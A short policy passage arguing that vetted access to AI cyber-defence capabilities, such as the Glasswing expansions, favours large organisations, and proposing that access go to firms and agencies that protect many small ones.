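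Vetting also favours organisations that are already well protected. The Glasswing expansions brought in roughly 200 organisations, starting with some of the world's largest technology companies. A small hospital or a town's water utility may run the same software but have no staff who could apply for access or use it well. It benefits when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, but it gets no such help with flaws in its own configuration or in programs that no Glasswing partner has examined.

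Anthropic now lets security teams apply for advanced cyber abilities on several of its models, which should help organisations that have security staff. To help the rest, a developer could give access to the firms and public agencies that each protect many small organisations. It would need to do this long before an open model matches those abilities, because after that the restriction would mostly hold back people who follow the rules.
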